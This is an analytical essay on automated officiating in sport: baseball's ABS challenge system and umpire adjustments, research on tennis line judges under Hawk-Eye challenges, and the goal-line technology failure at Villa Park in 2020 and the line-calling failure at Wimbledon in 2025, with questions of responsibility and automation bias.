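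Marte probably made a poor decision about risk, but the umpire misjudged the pitch, and Marte's failure to challenge does not make that judgement any better. In Hart's terms, the umpire is a scorer with a duty to apply the rule, whether or not anyone can appeal. It is also unfair to blame a team for missing a mistake that its players had no good reason to suspect.

Some of the remaining responsibility belongs to the league. ABS also tracks unchallenged pitches. According to OutKick's *How Have MLB Umpires Performed In The ABS Era So Far?*, which quotes Kendall Baker of Yahoo Sports, umpires wear earpieces and can ask the ABS operator whether they missed any pitch, challenged or not. An umpire can therefore learn within moments that a call was wrong but cannot correct it, because only players may challenge.

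The league could have told operators to report every clear mistake, much as the Korean league requires its ABS staff to speak up when an umpire announces the wrong ruling. It had defensible reasons for choosing a system that leaves most mistakes uncorrected, but it is still accountable for how many wrong calls stand, even though the umpire is at fault for each one.

### How umpires changed their calls

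The challenges also affected calls that nobody challenged, because umpires moved their own strike zones closer to the ABS zone, which could be used to overrule them. Lee and colleagues studied 4,114,256 called pitches by 141 umpires from 2015 to 24 August 2026, along with the 2026 season's challenges. For challenged pitches, they used the umpire's original call. They also recalculated where each pitch from earlier seasons had crossed the middle of the plate, to compare every season with the same ABS zone.

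They then separated two ways in which an umpire's calls can differ from that zone. An umpire may draw the line in the wrong place, for example by regularly giving strikes on pitches an inch too wide. Or the umpire may apply the line inconsistently, so that two pitches in the same spot receive different calls. For each edge of the zone, Lee and colleagues fitted a curve of this form:

probability of a strike = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ))

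Here d is how far inside the edge the pitch was, in inches, with negative values for pitches outside it. The umpires' own line, where a strike and a ball are equally likely, lies α inches outside the ABS edge. The quantity σ measures how gradually their calls change around that line, so a smaller σ means more consistent calls. The chance of a strike rises from about 27% for a pitch σ inches outside the line to about 73% for one σ inches inside it.

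The umpires' line and their consistency had both been changing for years before 2026, so a simple comparison with 2025 could have made an old trend look like an effect of the challenges. Lee and colleagues instead extended the 2015–2025 trend by one year and compared it with the umpires' calls in 2026. The umpires' line had moved inwards, towards the ABS zone, by more than the trend predicted. The change was clearest at the bottom of the zone and on the side away from the batter, with no clear departure from the trend at the top. Consistency stayed close to its trend.

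Umpires became more accurate mainly by calling fewer strikes on pitches outside the zone. In 2026 they called strikes on 25.0% of four-seam fastballs just outside the zone, down from 41.9% in an average earlier season. They called balls on 15.4% of those just inside it, almost unchanged from 15.3%. For changeups, which are slower, the share of pitches just inside the zone called balls rose from 13.3% to 18.1%. Most of these changes helped batters.

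This does not prove that the threat of being overruled changed the umpires' behaviour. The challenge format and the new definition of the zone took effect together and applied to every umpire, so there was no comparison group. Umpires may simply have been following the new definition. Tennis offers better evidence, because researchers have also found that officials there changed their calls after players could challenge them.

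Lee and colleagues looked for a more direct effect by comparing an umpire's later calls in the same game after a reversal with those after a failed challenge. When ABS had changed a ball to a strike, the umpire became more willing to call strikes near the same edge of the strike zone. When it had changed a strike to a ball, the umpire seemed to become less willing, but this could have been chance. Calls at the other edges did not clearly change. The adjustment was no longer detectable by the start of the umpire's next game, though the study could have missed a small effect.

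A player can therefore influence later calls by challenging an early one, at least for the rest of that game. This gives teams a reason to challenge that the run calculation above leaves out. It also means an umpire learns mainly from the mistakes players notice.

The challenges did not remove every known bias. Umpires still called the widest strike zone when the batter had three balls and no strikes, and the tightest when he had two strikes and no balls. Full automation in Korea had eliminated that pattern. Better-known batters, measured by All-Star Game appearances, had also enjoyed a tighter zone than others, but that advantage shrank in 2026. There was weaker evidence that the advantage for better-known pitchers also shrank.

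### Reversals by a tenth of an inch

Two weeks into the season, Ken Rosenthal of The Athletic reported that some umpires were unhappy with how the new format judged them. Bleacher Report's *New MLB Rumors Reveal Umps 'Quietly Stewing'* (2026) relays his account, in which the umpires complained of a "near-impossible standard". The Philadelphia catcher J.T. Realmuto, who won 81% of his challenges, also said at the end of the season that umpires dislike losing a call by less than a tenth of an inch.

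The stadium animation makes such a call look like a plain mistake. When ABS rules that a pitch was a ball, the display even shows how far it missed the zone. But the cameras also make measurement errors, and the league has given different accounts of how large they are. In 2021 a league executive said ABS was accurate to within about a tenth of an inch. Wang and colleagues cite a later New York Times article in which league officials gave a median error of 0.17 inches and said they were 99% confident that the error would be under 0.48 inches. If half of all measurements are off by more than 0.17 inches, ABS can easily place a pitch on the wrong side of a line only 0.1 inches away.

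Calls this close are not rare. Jacobs (2026), in *MLB's robot-assisted strike zone is exposing umpire errors in real time*, reports that ABS upheld two of the eight challenged calls in Bucknor's game in Cincinnati, both on pitches 0.1 inches from the edge. In those cases the uncertainty worked in Bucknor's favour. At the other extreme, one of the pitches he misjudged was 2.7 inches outside the zone, too far for any plausible tracking error to excuse the call.

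The umpires' complaint is stronger as an objection to what the public concludes from a narrow reversal than as an argument for letting the original call stand. In the curves that Lee and colleagues fitted, umpires' calls changed from ball to strike over nearly an inch on either side of their line, so an umpire is much less precise than the cameras. When the two disagree about a very close pitch, ABS is still more likely to be right. The league could keep the ABS ruling and also display the system's likely error, so that spectators could tell a clear mistake from a toss-up.

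The league used cameras to judge its umpires long before it used them to overrule calls. In 2001 it introduced a tracking system called QuesTec to train and evaluate them, and by 2008 it had pitch tracking in every ballpark. The economist John Charles Bradbury later examined QuesTec's effects. According to a summary by Lee and colleagues, he found some evidence that monitoring made umpires more diligent, but he stressed that they already responded to the league's instructions.

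In these private evaluations the league has allowed umpires a margin within which a wrong call did not count against them. According to press reports in 2025, a new labour agreement with the umpires' union had just reduced that margin from about two inches outside the zone to three-quarters of an inch on either side of the edge. ABS allows no margin. If the league kept its 2025 standard for the following season, an umpire could miss a pitch by half an inch and lose the challenge in front of a full stadium, yet the league would treat the call as acceptable. Umpires could then reasonably feel that the public was holding them to a stricter standard than their employer was.

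Newspapers and websites now rank umpires by their overturn rates. Among umpires with more than 100 challenged calls in 2026, Andy Fletcher had the highest rate, with 80 reversals out of 121 (66.1%), and Jansen Visconti had the lowest, with 43 out of 102 (42.2%). Fletcher may well have been less accurate, but these figures can't establish that because they leave out calls that nobody challenged and depend on which catchers and batters were playing and how many risks they took. A fair grade has to include every called pitch. Umpire Scorecards calculates such a grade, and it found that Bucknor made about 254 fewer correct calls over five years than an average umpire would be expected to make on the same pitches, the worst total in the league. That total is much better evidence against him than his overturn rate, which was 78% after the first week of the season.

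Umpires could avoid the public reversals if ABS called every pitch, and league executives told Wang and colleagues that some umpires would prefer this. *The MLB's Automated Ball-Strike System* nevertheless predicts that the umpires' union would oppose it, although the union's agreements with the league in 2019 and 2024 showed some support for the technology. Both accounts may be right, because an individual umpire may be glad to stop taking the blame for balls and strikes, while the union has to consider what its members' work would be worth if they no longer called them.

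## How tennis officials changed their calls once they could be overruled

Tennis is a cleaner test than baseball of whether officials change their calls once someone can overrule them. Baseball's strike zone changed in the same season that challenges began, but the lines on a tennis court didn't change when tournaments started letting players challenge line calls in 2006. Hawk-Eye's cameras had also recorded where balls landed at some earlier tournaments, so researchers can judge officials by the same standard before and after challenges began.

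*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) examines officials' calls in 698 men's singles matches played between 2005 and 2008. Players could challenge calls in 589 matches but not in the other 109. Once challenges began, officials wrongly called more balls "in" and wrongly called fewer "out", while their total number of mistakes changed little. The most likely explanation involves what the rules required after a reversal.

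### The challenge procedure

The men's tour first allowed challenges in March 2006, at the tournament now called the Miami Open, and the US Open and many other tournaments followed that year. A match then had up to ten officials, usually nine line judges who each watched particular lines and a chair umpire who ran the match and could overrule them. Each player received two or three challenges per set and kept any that succeeded. A large screen showed the ball's path and landing point to the players, officials and crowd. According to Fortune (2024), Wimbledon used this system for nearly two decades before it decided to replace its line judges, who usually numbered about 300.

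Hawk-Eye's ruling on where the ball had landed was final, but it did not always settle who won the point. If officials had wrongly called a ball "in", a successful challenge normally gave the point to the challenger, except on a first serve, when the server took a second serve. A wrong "out" call was harder to correct because it had already stopped play. The chair umpire had to judge whether the call had hindered an opponent who might otherwise have returned the ball. If so, the players replayed the point. If not, the player who had hit the ball won it. Either decision could anger someone, and a replay could take away a player's advantage in the rally.

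### Working out the original calls

Hawk-Eye's files recorded where every ball bounced and who won each point, but not what the officials called. Almog and colleagues therefore inferred the calls from what happened next. If a player hit a ball out and still won the point, or if at least three more strokes followed, the officials must have called the ball "in". If every ball in a point landed in and the last player to hit lost the point, the officials must have called that player's shot "out". A second serve after a first serve that landed in also indicated a wrong "out" call.

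For matches with challenges, the researchers also needed to know which calls Hawk-Eye had reversed, so they matched 2,038 of 2,108 recorded challenges to the right tournament data. They then checked their methods against video of 43 matches, and each of the four rules for spotting mistakes was right between 86% and 98% of the time. The second-serve rule was the least accurate, partly because players also repeat a serve that clips the net and lands in.

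The study treats Hawk-Eye's positions as correct, although the company reports an average error of 3.6 mm. Some of the closest calls counted as mistakes may therefore have been correct, but this measurement error would not produce a change between the two periods unless it had changed too.

Before challenges were introduced, officials were wrong on 0.61% of all bounces, because most balls land far from any line. They were wrong on 13.9% of bounces within 100 mm of a line and 32.9% of those within 20 mm, less than a third of the width of a tennis ball.

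### More wrong "in" calls and fewer wrong "out" calls

Officials had been calling too many close balls "out". Before players could challenge calls, about 52% of the balls within 20 mm of a line were in, but officials called only 42.8% of them "in". A 2008 study of Wimbledon, which Almog and colleagues cite, found the same tendency and linked it to a known illusion. People see a moving object slightly further along its path than it is, so a ball that lands just inside the baseline can look out.

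With challenges in force, officials called 49.0% of these balls "in", after adjustment for differences between the matches. The rate of mistakes rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line and fell by 4.1 points for those up to 20 mm inside. The rise is on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.052), meaning a difference at least this large would appear about 5% of the time if nothing had really changed. The evidence for the fall is much weaker on its own (p = 0.256). An earlier draft also reported a fall of 7.7 points for balls 20 to 40 mm inside the line, which suggests that the drop in wrong "out" calls extended beyond the closest balls.

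Overall accuracy may have improved slightly. The mistake rate for all balls landing within 100 mm of the line fell by 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 2.7 points to a rise of about 0.5. It is therefore unlikely that officials became much more careless because they knew Hawk-Eye could correct them.

Most of the estimated improvement came from shots other than serves, where the mistake rate fell by 2.3 percentage points, or 17%. The change for serves was close to zero. Serves travel almost twice as fast as other shots on average, but line judges know when one is coming and roughly where it will land. Before challenges were introduced, they made fewer mistakes on the slowest quarter of serves than on the fastest quarter of other shots, even though the serves were faster. Line judges may have more room to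 improve during rallies by concentrating harder, but the study did not measure concentration, and the difference in improvement between serves and other shots could be due to chance.

Officials also adjusted their calls during matches, as baseball umpires did during games. They became less likely to call later close balls "in" after Hawk-Eye changed an "in" call to "out", and more likely to after it changed an "out" call to "in". The second effect was stronger in the study's main statistical model. Officials adjusted more after a reversal than after a failed challenge.

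### Why officials might avoid a wrong "out" call

A wrong "in" call was easier to correct than a wrong "out" call, so an unsure official could avoid an argument about whether to replay the point by calling the ball "in".

Officials became more willing to call balls "in" once they could be overruled, even though Hawk-Eye corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls within 100 mm of the line and only 22% of wrong "out" calls. If they had cared only about how often they were overruled, they should have become warier of calling balls "in". The kind of mistake or its consequences must have mattered to them.

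Learning is a more serious rival explanation. Officials had been calling too many balls "out", so accurate feedback could have taught them to call more balls "in" even if both mistakes had been equally easy to repair. But in the study's matches, Hawk-Eye reversed 297 close "in" calls and only 192 close "out" calls, so officials who made the same adjustment after every reversal would have ended up calling more balls "out". To learn from reversals alone to call more balls "in", they must have given more weight to a reversed "out" call, which is likely given the trouble over replaying points. They may also have learned from television replays or from colleagues, which the data do not cover.

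The explanation is incomplete because the chair umpire had to decide whether to replay a point, but line judges made most of the original calls. Line judges may have wanted to spare the chair umpire an argument, or chair umpires may have become less willing to overrule an "in" call. The records do not show when a chair umpire overruled a line judge, so the study cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

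### How the researchers changed their explanation

The first version of the study, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), emphasized the psychological burden of being overruled by AI. It modeled officials as deciding how attentive to be by weighing the effort against the consequences of a mistake, an approach economists call rational inattention.

In an early draft, Almog and colleagues assigned officials a score of 1 for a correct call and 0 for a mistake that nobody challenged. They then used officials' calls on balls within 20 mm of the line to calculate the score officials implicitly gave to being overruled. A reversed "in" call scored about 0.91, almost as good as a correct call, presumably because officials were glad that the right decision stood. A reversed "out" call scored about −1.00, much worse than an unchallenged mistake. The 2024 version concluded that officials cared twice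 as much about wrong "out" calls once Hawk-Eye could overrule them.

But the model could not show why officials found a reversed "out" call so unpleasant. The score of −1.00 combined shame and embarrassment with any argument that followed, so it would have been the same if officials had felt no shame and only dreaded the argument. The 2026 version therefore treats embarrassment as one possible explanation, alongside reputation, learning, strategic behaviour and the wish to avoid a contentious replay decision. It also says officials might have reacted the same way to a human reviewer.

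The main estimates hardly changed between versions, but the researchers became less certain of them. The early draft described the 8.6-point rise as significant at the 1% level and the 4.1-point fall at the 5% level. Its accuracy estimates allowed for similarities between calls in the same match, whereas those in the 2026 version allow for similarities between all calls at the same tournament. This is more cautious, because matches at one tournament share a surface, a season and probably many of the same officials. Only seven tournaments in the study took place without challenges, so their 109 matches provide less independent evidence about the old system than 109 unrelated matches would.

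The claim about accuracy also became weaker. The 2024 summary said that officials had lowered their overall mistake rate, but the 2026 version concludes only that there is no evidence that they became worse. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024), an article for general readers, followed the earlier version, reporting that officials had become more accurate overall but made more mistakes on close serves.

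### What the change was worth

If officials change their calls once challenges begin, a tournament would misjudge the value of challenges by working out how many of the officials' earlier mistakes Hawk-Eye would have corrected. The counts that Almog and colleagues publish show how large the error would be. The table gives the mistakes per 1,000 balls within 100 mm of a line. Its third row assumes that officials carried on as before and that Hawk-Eye corrected 34% of their wrong "in" calls and 22% of their wrong "out" calls, the shares it corrected in practice.

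| | Wrong "in" calls | Wrong "out" calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without challenges | 56 | 83 | 139 |
| With challenges, before correction | 62 | 63 | 125 |
| Expected after correction if officials had not changed | 37 | 65 | 102 |
| Actual result after correction | 41 | 49 | 90 |

If officials had kept making calls as they did before, challenges would have removed 37 mistakes per 1,000. Mistakes actually fell by 49 per 1,000, about 32% more than that. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm and a corrected mistake does none, challenges were about a third more valuable than the forecast based on their old calls suggests.

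The result depends on those assumptions. Compared with the forecast, there were 16 fewer wrong "out" calls left standing but 4 more wrong "in" calls. If a wrong "in" call were more than about four times as harmful as a wrong "out" call, the 4 extra mistakes would outweigh the 16 avoided, and the forecast would have overstated the value of challenges. That seems unlikely in tennis, because a wrong "out" call that stands stops the rally at once, while a player who suffers a wrong "in" call can often still return the ball and win the point.

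Mistakes can also do harm even when they are corrected, because replaying a point does not restore the rally a player was winning. If correcting a wrong "out" call removes only half the harm, while correcting a wrong "in" call removes all of it, challenges prevent the harm of about 42 mistakes per 1,000 close balls, down from 49. The forecast falls further, from 37 to 28, because more of the forecast benefit comes from Hawk-Eye correcting wrong "out" calls. The actual benefit is then about 50% larger than the forecast, because officials had avoided many of the mistakes that are hardest to repair.

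The tournament must also pay for the cameras and the people who run them. Much of that cost is fixed, so the cost per call falls as a tournament uses the system for more matches. Almog and colleagues point out that only the combined savings from the two kinds of mistake have to cover the cost. Reducing wrong "out" calls could justify the system even if wrong "in" calls had become more common.

### Who is responsible for the new pattern of mistakes

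An official who misjudges a ball is still at fault for that call, but the study suggests that the people who designed the challenge procedure share responsibility for which mistakes officials tend to make. The tours chose to show corrections on a big screen during matches, and the rules left the chair umpire to decide what happened to an interrupted point. If a tour criticised its officials for calling too many balls "in", it would partly be criticising an effect of this procedure.

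The difference between the two mistakes was partly unavoidable, because no rule can restart a rally from the exact position in which it stopped. The designers could have removed the chair umpire's discretion by ordering a replay every time, but then a player whose unreturnable shot had been wrongly called "out" would have had to win the point again. Their choice was reasonable, and in 2006 they had little evidence of how officials would respond, so they may not have been at fault. They were still accountable for the trade-off, especially once data showed how calls had changed.

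The study does not show how to divide responsibility for any one call. An increase of 8.6 percentage points means about one extra mistake for every 12 balls that land just out, and nothing distinguishes that mistake from the others. The data also describe whole crews without identifying the officials, so a tour could not use the data to show that a particular line judge had become reluctant to call balls "out".

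It is also uncertain whether challenges caused the change. The tour did not randomly choose which tournaments would have them, and almost all the tournaments without challenges came first, so something else that changed over those years could be responsible. Almog and colleagues found that the speed of the balls and where they landed were similar in both periods. A leading tennis official told them that there had been no substantial change in who the officials were, how the tour trained and assessed them, or where line judges stood. When the researchers looked only at tournaments held both with and without challenges, the estimated effect remained large but was less precise.

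In the early draft, the share of close balls called "in" rose by about 0.45 percentage points a month after challenges began, though this trend could have been chance (p = 0.11). Officials may have needed time to get used to challenges, but a slow change with another cause would look much the same, so the timing does not settle the matter either. The data end in 2008, so they do not show whether officials kept their new habits over the many years that Wimbledon and other tournaments kept using the system.

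## When the system gives no signal: Villa Park 2020 and Wimbledon 2025

Some officiating systems produce a signal only when a ball has crossed a line. Goal-line technology makes the referee's watch vibrate for a goal, and live electronic line calling (ELC), which replaces line judges, plays an automated voice when a ball lands out. No signal normally means that there was no goal or that the ball was in, but it can also mean that the system did not detect the ball.

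In Korean baseball, ABS gives a ruling on every pitch, so an umpire who hears nothing knows that something has gone wrong. A football referee or tennis umpire can't tell from silence that the system has failed. In a Premier League match in 2020 and a Wimbledon match in 2025, the system missed a ball that had clearly crossed a line, and no official made the call instead.

### The goal at Villa Park

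Aston Villa played Sheffield United at Villa Park on 17 June 2020, in the Premier League's first match after a 100-day break caused by the pandemic. In the 42nd minute, Villa's goalkeeper, Orjan Nyland, fumbled a free kick, collided with a team-mate and fell into the side of the net with the ball. Replays showed he had carried it over the line. The referee, Michael Oliver, pointed to his watch to show that it had not signalled a goal. Play continued, and the match finished 0–0.

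Hawk-Eye, which ran the technology, apologised unreservedly. According to the Premier League's *MW30 VAR review*, the company said the goalkeeper, a defender and the goalpost had blocked the view of all seven cameras around the goal. The system needs several cameras to see the ball at once because it works out the ball's position by combining their angles. Sky Sports' *Sheffield United 'ghost goal'* reports that the blocked views also prevented anyone from producing the usual 3D animation of the incident.

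Hawk-Eye said it had never seen so much obstruction in more than 9,000 matches. Many matches have no scramble on the goal line, so the chance of failure when there is one is probably a good deal higher than one in 9,000. Hawk-Eye's statement also covered only failures caused by obstruction. In BBC Sport's *Goalline technology*, the former Premier League referee Mark Clattenburg recalled his watch signalling goals when the ball had not gone in.

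The company added that officials had tested the system before the match and that it had "remained functional throughout". This may be true, since the software was presumably designed to send nothing when it could not find the ball. But Oliver had no way to tell whether the lack of a signal meant that the system had failed to find the ball or had determined that it stayed out.

Sky Sports' *Bournemouth to discuss claim against Hawk-Eye for ghost goal* reports that Oliver eventually received an alert in the dressing room at half-time. Sporting Life reports that he apologised to Sheffield United's manager, Chris Wilder, during the interval.

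### Why the VAR did not step in

Oliver probably lacked a clear view of the ball. His assistant did not flag, which suggests that he lacked one too. The video assistant referee (VAR), Paul Tierney, could have watched the replays, but Sky Sports reports that he did not check the incident.

Professional Game Match Officials Limited (PGMOL), the body responsible for the Premier League's referees, admitted that the rules allowed a VAR to check possible goals. It said Tierney had not intervened because the officials on the pitch had received no signal and because the situation was unique. According to an explainer in the Guernsey Press (2020), nothing in the protocol prevented a check, and Tierney would not have needed to find a "clear and obvious" error because whether a ball has crossed a line is a question of fact. The explainer also says that no review was possible because play had continued,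 which is hard to reconcile with its claim that nothing in the protocol prevented a check.

PGMOL's explanation is weak because the missing signal was a reason to check. If the watch had vibrated, nobody would have needed Tierney's help to spot the goal.

Clattenburg suspected that Tierney had relied on the technology. He imagined the VAR thinking, "Why do we need to make a decision?", and called this a "fundamental flaw". Wilder said he had been waiting for somebody in the VAR's control room to "show a bit of courage". He recalled standing in the rain for ten minutes at Tottenham earlier in the season while officials decided whether one of his players had a toe offside. Both men were guessing at Tierney's reasons, but PGMOL's statement supports their guess, since PGMOL gave the lack of a signal from the system as a reason for not intervening.

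The barrister Thomas Horton was more sympathetic, telling Sky Sports that anyone would have done the same as Oliver and the VAR, given that the technology met the required standard and had passed its pre-match test. This is a good defence of Oliver, who saw the incident once, at full speed, and had good reason to trust the watch over his own eyes, but a much weaker one of Tierney, who could easily have looked again. A test before kick-off can show that the equipment works, but not that the cameras will have a clear view of a ball in a goalkeeper's arms 42 minutes later.

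It is unclear how much the incident changed PGMOL's approach. BBC Sport understood that PGMOL would discuss how to handle similar cases, while Sky Sports reported that PGMOL did not intend to make VARs check every future failure of goal-line technology.

### One point and a relegation

Villa finished the season in 17th place, one point above Bournemouth, who went down to the second division. Without the point from the 0–0 draw, Villa would have gone down instead, on goal difference. Powell, Vale and Barnard (2020), in *Sport and technology*, an article for the law firm Irwin Mitchell, put the cost of relegation at around £200 million. Sheffield United would still have finished ninth with the two extra points for a win, so Bournemouth, who had not played in the match, had the most to complain about.

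Bournemouth's board planned to discuss a claim against Hawk-Eye, but in the week after the season ended it had not yet instructed lawyers. The Premier League had a contract with the company but, as Powell and colleagues understood it, the clubs did not. Bournemouth would therefore probably have had to sue for negligence. It would have needed to prove that Hawk-Eye owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the club would not have suffered the loss without the breach.

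Lawyers disagreed about whether Hawk-Eye owed a duty of care. Horton thought it arguable that it did, because anyone could foresee that a club might lose points, and therefore money, if goal-line technology failed. Powell and colleagues doubted that Hawk-Eye could have foreseen harm to a club that wasn't playing in the match.

A court deciding whether there had been a breach might have asked whether Hawk-Eye had tested the system fully, put the cameras in the right places and operated them correctly. If Hawk-Eye had done all three, the obstruction may have been nobody's fault. Horton thought a single such failure in 9,000 matches made negligence hard to prove.

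Causation was even harder to establish. Villa played nine more matches after the draw with Sheffield United, and without the point from that draw, one extra point from any of those matches would have kept Villa up. Powell and colleagues assume that Villa would have lost to Sheffield United if the goal had counted, but even that is uncertain. The score was 0–0 shortly before half-time, so Villa would have had the whole second half to equalise, and both teams would have played differently. Taking one point off Villa's final total shows how close the relegation battle was, but cannot establish who would have gone down.

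Hawk-Eye owed the league and its clubs an explanation, even if it owed Bournemouth no money. It named the cause after the match and apologised. But when the season ended almost six weeks later, Sky Sports noted that images of the blocked cameras had still not appeared. Without them, outsiders had to take the company's word that no adjustment to the cameras or software would have helped.

### The missing call on Centre Court

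In October 2024 the All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, announced that live ELC would replace its line judges. It had tested the technology during that year's tournament and considered it "sufficiently robust".

On 6 July 2025, at the first Wimbledon without line judges, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova of Russia played Britain's Sonay Kartal in the fourth round on Centre Court. At 4–4 in the first set, Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning her service game when Kartal hit a backhand clearly beyond the baseline. The system did not call it out. Pavlyuchenkova stopped, and the chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted play.

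BBC Sport's *'Human error'* reports that Helwerth then told the crowd he would check whether the system was running, because there had been no audio call. After a phone call, he announced that the system had been unable to track the last point and ordered the players to replay it. Kartal won the replayed point and then the game, so she led 5–4 when she should have been 5–4 behind. Pavlyuchenkova told Helwerth, "You took the game away from me." She later saved a set point and won the match 7–6, 6–4.

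The operators had switched off the tracking on part of Pavlyuchenkova's side of the court for that entire game, and the system missed three calls. Helwerth, unaware that the tracking was off, made two of them himself before the shot that caused the argument.

### What the umpire could do

Wimbledon's rules covered a missing signal. If the system fails to make a call, "the call shall be made by the chair umpire", and the players replay the point only if the umpire cannot tell whether the ball was in or out. The rule applies on the last shot of a point or when a player stops play, as Pavlyuchenkova did.

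Whether Helwerth was right to order a replay therefore depends on what he saw. Pavlyuchenkova said he told her after the match that he had seen the ball out. If so, he should have given her the point, which would have won her the game. She argued that if the umpire didn't make such decisions, "we could have also had a match without a chair umpire". The former Wimbledon champion Pat Cash agreed, saying the ball had landed so far out that it didn't matter what the machine had done.

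The club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, assumed that Helwerth felt he had not seen the ball properly, in which case a replay was correct. Kartal also defended him, saying she had not known whether her shot was in and thought a replay was the fairest solution. Helwerth may have thought the ball was probably out but not been sure enough to end a game on it.

Pavlyuchenkova wondered whether Helwerth had favoured Kartal because she was British, or had been "scared to take such a big decision". His training is another possible explanation. The International Tennis Federation's procedures for umpires (ITF, 2025) let a chair umpire overrule a line judge only for a clear mistake. The umpire must be certain beyond reasonable doubt, act almost immediately and never change a call because a player has protested. Helwerth was not overruling anybody, since neither a person nor the system had ruled the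 ball in. But to an umpire used to those restrictions, calling a ball out after a player has stopped and complained may feel much like a forbidden overrule.

The rule is also harder to apply when nobody has told the umpire that the system is off. If Helwerth had known, he would have watched that part of the court knowing that he alone was responsible for calling it. The ITF's procedures require a review official, who works in a booth with the system's operators, to monitor the equipment and tell the umpire immediately if it stops working. The match must then stop. If the repair will take too long, the tournament's referee can suspend play, move the match to another court, bring in any available line judges, or have the chair umpire call every line.

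These precautions all depended on someone noticing and reporting the failure. Helwerth had a clue, because he had already called two balls out without hearing the automated voice, and he might have asked the booth about it then. But an umpire who has just made a quick, uncontroversial call may not notice that the automated call never came.

### The club's changing account

The All England Club first said that the system had been off for the point in question because of "operator error". Later that Sunday, after investigating further, it said that part of the court had gone untracked for a whole game. This second statement, quoted in Sky Sports' *Wimbledon officials apologise to players after line-calling technology turned off in malfunction* (2025), said that Helwerth "was not made aware" of the problem and had "followed the established process".

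On Monday, Bolton seemed less certain that Helwerth had done nothing wrong. In KSL's *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake by the tech* (2025), an Associated Press report, she described him as one of several people at fault, along with the review official and the Hawk-Eye official, who should have told him that the tracking was off. She pointed out that he could have made the call himself, as he had twice before. This is hard to reconcile with the club's statement that he had followed the process. If he could not judge the shot, the rules required a replay and he was not at fault, but if he saw it land out, he did not follow the rules. Bolton was only assuming what he had seen, so she had no sound basis for blaming him.

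Hours later, the club announced that operators could no longer switch off the ball tracking manually, so that "this error cannot now be repeated".

The club's changing account was not necessarily a sign of bad faith, since it corrected its first statement within hours and the correction made the failure look worse. But Bolton refused to say who had made the mistake, exactly how it had happened or what safeguards had been in place. She had good reason to withhold the operator's name, since releasing it would have invited abuse without making the next match any safer. The other details mattered more because players needed them to judge whether they could rely on the system for the rest of the tournament.

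### Operator error or design fault

Bolton said repeatedly that the technology had worked "optimally" and that the failure was human. This defines success too narrowly, as did Hawk-Eye's claim in 2020 that its system had remained functional. The players needed the system to call balls out, and for one game it could not do so on part of the court.

She also objected to calling the system artificial intelligence, because it needs humans to make sure it is working. If so, the operators' controls are as important as the cameras. Operators normally shut the system down between matches, and someone evidently did so by accident during one. This was possible because the controls let an operator turn off tracking on part of the court in the middle of a game. It went unnoticed because nothing on court showed that the tracking was off, and the review official did not warn the umpire.

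Eighteen months before the Centre Court match, the LTA, Britain's governing body for tennis, warned of "operator error" in its guide for officials, *Working with Electronic Line Calling* (2024). An operator had to select the correct service box and start the tracking before every serve, so a quick underarm serve could come before they were ready. The guide does not mention anyone turning off part of a court, and in it the LTA also claims that live ELC leaves no incorrect calls in a match. Still, the organisers could have known that an operator's mistake might cause a missing call, and could have planned how to alert the umpire.

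The speed of the repair also suggests a design fault. The club removed the off switch about a day after the incident, so operators evidently did not need it during play. This is easier to see with hindsight, and an off switch has legitimate uses, such as silencing a system that has started calling good balls out. But the designers could have kept the switch and made it warn the umpire whenever anyone used it.

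The operator was probably at fault for a small slip, and Hawk-Eye and the club were at fault for letting it go unnoticed and affect a match. Blaming the whole failure on "human error" is therefore misleading, although the term accurately describes the slip. The label works rather like Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the operator remained anonymous and Pavlyuchenkova directed her anger at the umpire she could see.

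Removing the switch eliminated only one cause of missing calls. Later in the tournament, another system failure caused a point to be replayed in the men's quarter-final between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov.

A more general solution is to show officials whether the system is tracking the ball. A light on the umpire's tablet could stay on while the cameras have the ball in view and go out when they lose it. If the system made no call, the umpire would treat the ball as in when the light was on and decide for themselves when it was off. Goal-line technology could similarly warn the VAR whenever it lost the ball close to the goal. The designers would have to set the threshold for these warnings carefully, since cameras may often lose a ball for a moment when nothing is at stake, and officials soon learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false. But with such a warning, the officials in both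 matches would have known that they could not rely on the system's silence.

### What Wimbledon changed in 2026

For the 2026 tournament, the All England Club put the words "out" and "fault" on every court's scoreboard when the system made those calls. The club announced the change in *Celebrating 100 Days to Go Until The Championships 2026* (2026), citing feedback about live ELC. Sky Sports' *Wimbledon* explains that spectators had struggled to hear the automated voice. The display helps people who don't hear a call. But if the system misses the ball, the scoreboard shows neither word, just as when a ball is in.

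Wimbledon also introduced video review on six show courts. Players could request unlimited reviews of some of the chair umpire's judgement calls, such as whether a ball had bounced twice or touched a player. They still could not challenge line calls (Reuters, *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology*, 2026).

After her match, Pavlyuchenkova asked for video checks like football's, but the club introduced them for the umpire's judgement decisions, not for line calls. Leaving out line calls makes sense if the tracking system is more accurate than any replay, but not when the system has made no call. A replay would then be the best evidence available, yet the club's examples of reviewable decisions did not include line calls that the umpire makes when the system misses one.

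The main safeguard against an unnoticed failure is still a human review official in a booth. Grand Slam Tennis' *2026 Official Grand Slam Rule Book* (2026), which covers Wimbledon and the other three major tournaments, requires this official to monitor the system and report any malfunction immediately. The ITF's procedures already required this in 2025.

### Whether officials can still step in

Both incidents look like omission errors caused by automation bias, but Oliver probably had no other evidence that the system was wrong. He was more like the operators at Three Mile Island, who had nothing better than a misleading gauge. Tierney is a clearer example of automation bias, because the evidence was on video and he did not look at it.

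Helwerth noticed that a call was missing, stopped the match and asked about it. If Pavlyuchenkova's account is right, he had seen the ball land out himself, and his mistake was to let the system's failure decide the point.

He evidently could still call lines from the chair, since he had done it twice in the same game. But Wimbledon had used line judges until the previous year, and umpires who spend their whole careers with live ELC will have much less practice. If a system failed and they had to call every line, they could be as out of practice as the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

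According to eNCA's *Wimbledon changes line-calling system after embarrassing blunder* (2025), about 80 former line judges worked at the 2025 tournament as match assistants, two to a court. Bolton saw no reason to put them back on the lines, because the system only needed to be switched on. They would be a useful reserve during a longer failure, but only while they keep their skills.

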